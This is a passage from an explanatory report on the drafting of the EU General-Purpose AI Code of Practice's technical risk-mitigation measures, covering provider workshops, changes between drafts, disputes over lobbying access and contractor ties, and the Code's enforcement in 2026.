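- regular updates and performance checks
- measures to identify and reduce possible misuse

By comparison, the leading measures in one set of transparency questions had the support of only about half of the respondents.

Measures described this generally are easy to support. Few people would tell a regulator that they oppose reliable models, and a company that supports guardrails may still dispute how strong they must be, who tests them and whether a failed test should delay a release. The percentages also gave a picture agency the same weight as a company that trains frontier models. CEPIC's list has no separate item for protecting model weights against theft, a central part of the group's remit.

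The written answers could be more useful, because respondents could explain what they would accept and why. The AI Office planned to publish only a summary of aggregated data, without quoting respondents directly, so the public would not see how the Chairs had interpreted the answers until the draft came out. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Leaders on EU's AI code of practice named as work kicks off* that the draft was due in early November. The 13 unpaid experts had about five weeks to work through almost 430 submissions and write it.

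## How the arrangement worked from October 2024 onwards

### The provider workshop of 23 October 2024

The Chairs and Vice-Chairs met the model providers three weeks after the opening plenary, before publishing a draft of the Code. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the programme had an opening session, a discussion on transparency and copyright for Working Group 1, and a single discussion on systemic risk for Working Groups 2, 3 and 4. The AI Office was already treating those three groups' work as one subject, at least when it talked to companies.

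That suited the providers but meant Working Group 3 had to share its first meeting with the people who knew most about protecting large models.

The Chairs led the discussion with prepared questions, some based on providers' responses to the public consultation. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The promised minutes would be only "high-level", so a campaign group could learn at most that a company had objected to a measure, but not which company.

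Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought these workshops might matter more than the working groups. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a CSIS analysis of the first draft, Caroli wrote that model providers made up 4% of participants in the opening plenary, industry 21%, and academics and individual experts more than two-thirds. With so few providers in such a large group, Caroli expected the "true, unfiltered interactions" to happen in the workshops, which Caroli called a fifth subgroup.

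### What the first draft placed under technical mitigation

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, about a week later than planned. It titled Working Group 3 "Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk". Working Group 4, whose remit in the call was internal risk management and governance, became "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk".

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three measures under technical mitigation. Two of them depend on a Safety and Security Framework, a provider's own written policy for managing systemic risk.

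- Measure 12 asked providers to set out in the framework which safety and security mitigations they would use at each level of risk. The mitigations had to keep risk below an "intolerable" level at a minimum.
- Measure 13 asked for a Safety and Security Report on each model, with the results of the risk assessment and evidence of how well the mitigations worked.
- Measure 14 asked providers to state in advance when they would stop developing a model, hold it back from release or withdraw it.

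Only Measure 12 clearly matches the group's task in the call, which was to identify technical mitigation measures. Cancelling a release is a management decision, which a reader of the call would have expected under governance. If the headings reflect who did the work, the group's mandate had grown considerably in six weeks. However, the draft does not list who wrote each measure, and the Chairs wrote that the groups were "working in close collaboration".

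The Chairs admitted that they had not had time to write detailed proposals. On security, they asked participants which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models and how those should differ from standards in other fields. This was a basic question for a group whose remit had included cybersecurity from the start, and it makes the lack of an evident security specialist among the group's three leaders look like a more serious weakness. Still, asking in November was better than guessing. Participants had two weeks to answer.

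### From three measures to a joint chapter

The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. By then the drafters had merged the material on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes 16 commitments in a single section on safety and security.

The final Code of 10 July 2025 has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The cover of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists all nine Chairs and Vice-Chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4. That chapter contains recognisable successors to the three technical measures of the first draft.

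| First draft, November 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Measure 12: which mitigations apply at which level of risk | Commitment 1, on the provider's framework |
| Measure 12: safety mitigations | Commitment 5 |
| Measure 12: security mitigations | Commitment 6 |
| Measure 13: reports on each model | Commitment 7 |
| Measure 14: whether to proceed | Commitment 4 |

Commitment 5, "Safety mitigations", requires safeguards that keep a model's systemic risks acceptable throughout its life and that keep working when people try to break them. The examples include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

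Commitment 6, "Security mitigations", requires enough cybersecurity to prevent model theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A provider must name the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and apply a list of protections or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. In the text on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page maintained by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, the commitment exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

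The lack of common severity tiers had made it hard for Working Group 3 to say how strong protections should be, and the drafters never agreed on any. Instead, each provider defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. At least one must lie above what the model can currently do. The provider then describes which mitigations each tier would require. This got the drafters out of a difficult dispute and left room for better science later, but two companies with equally dangerous models can now set different levels of protection and both defend them under the Code.

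Meetings were still divided among the three groups in March 2025, when the Commission invited participants to the discussions of their respective working groups. The text, however, was no longer organised by group. It follows a provider's work from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider mitigates the risk and assesses it again. The nine leaders wrote in a joint statement that the Commission had appointed them to lead the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter, although in September 2024 it had appointed them to three separate groups.

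The merger dealt with the boundary problems that a coordinating Chair might have handled, had there been one. But it also means outsiders cannot tell which sentences came from Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar, so it is hard to credit or blame them for a particular rule.

### The missed deadline

The AI Office had planned to finish the Code in April 2025, but the Code came out ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May. An official told Kroet that the Commission had received several requests to extend the consultations (*EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*).

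The explanation is plausible, because participants had complained about the pace for months. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they sometimes had to apply to speak about a draft before they had received it. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, about a "rushed procedure". The third draft had also arrived almost a month late.

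But the official did not say who had asked for more time, and the Commission was also under political pressure. The US mission to the EU had written to the Commission that April to oppose the Code, and Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. Either could have delayed the final text even if no one had asked for more time.

The delay cut the time for assessing and signing the Code before the providers' duties began from three months to 23 days.

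### The dispute over access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published the investigation behind their claim that tech companies had "structural advantages". They based it on interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers. Fifteen US companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, were invited to the provider workshops. Other participants had to rely on the working groups and plenaries, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said they could react to a speaker only with emojis.

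Sources also told the two groups that the AI Office never distributed the promised minutes of the provider workshops. If that is right, it is the most serious of these complaints, because the AI Office would have broken its own promise.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of the October workshop, which offered providers meetings "in addition to" the working groups. Civil society got a workshop only after the third draft, and Van der Geest said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

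Providers made up 4% of the opening plenary, and Google had told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The workshops could have been better defended as making up for this imbalance, although being outnumbered mattered less than it would in a parliament because the working groups did not decide anything by vote. Time with the people writing the text mattered more, and providers got more of it.

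Whether the access changed the rules depends on the working group. The investigation's clearest example is the list of risks, which Working Group 2 covered. Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The investigation also lists several copyright obligations that became weaker between drafts.

For technical mitigation the evidence is thinner. One source at a non-profit described industry pushback on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but called it "nothing compared to" the pushback on copyright. A comparison of the first draft with the final chapter gives a mixed picture:

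- The first draft would have let a provider proceed with an otherwise unacceptable model on the strength of a cost-benefit analysis. Commitment 4 has no such exception.
- The first draft asked providers to specify when a decision would need input or authorisation from outside bodies such as the AI Office. The final chapter only asks them to describe whether outside input plays a part and, if so, how.

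The first change made the rules stricter, although providers still set their own criteria for what is acceptable. The second change weakened the rules, and neither change shows who persuaded the drafters.

Participants submitted their last comments at the end of March, and the Chairs then finished the text in private. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Their accusation is against the Commission, not the Chairs, and is harder to check than the complaint about the workshops, because the workshops at least appeared in a public timetable.

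Some civil society organisations saw the process as captured. *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that others applauded the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge it demanded a barrier. That barrier was probably high in Working Group 3, where a useful comment might require knowing how companies store and protect model weights.

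### The support contract

The two campaign groups also objected to the firms that helped the AI Office run the process. The Commission had awarded the support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. In June 2025 the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules, Kroet reported.

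Wavestone had agreed in 2023 to help Microsoft bring its Copilot AI assistant to French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the paying corporate members of CEPS. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance".

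Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was legal but possibly problematic democratically, and wanted to know whether the firms had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to say what it did under the contract, citing its customers' privacy. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that, according to the campaign groups, the Commission did not respond to their follow-up questions. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint.

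How serious the conflict was depends on what the contractors did. Insiders described mostly administrative work, such as communications, contact with participants and collecting questions for meetings. But they also said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, which was the task most open to bias. Nobody has produced an example of a slanted summary.

The AI Office chose the Chairs separately and under different rules, and the complaint as reported concerned only the firms, so none of this is evidence against the Chairs. The firms' independence still mattered to Working Group 3, because even an impartial Chair who relied on such a summary could have written a slanted rule in good faith.

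### The Code in 2026

The Code remains voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign.

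The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, and signing has had more practical weight since then. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered copyright and the safety and security chapter.

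Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar seem to have no formal role in the taskforce or in future reviews of the Code. The Commission describes the taskforce as a body of signatories and assigns the reviews to the AI Office, without mentioning the former Chairs. The AI Office could still consult them informally.

On the day of publication, the three tried to influence what came next by issuing the joint statement with the other six leaders of the systemic-risk groups. The Future of Life Institute reproduces it with the chapter. They wrote that they had drafted the rules assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them, and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

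They also asked for regular updates, for example every two years. The European Commission now promises a review at least that often in its *General FAQ*. Signatories will be invited to sign any new version, so an update will not bind them automatically.

The Commission has reused this arrangement of appointed chairs and working groups for its code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Officials presumably thought it had worked well enough the first time, though they may also have preferred a familiar procedure to designing a new one.
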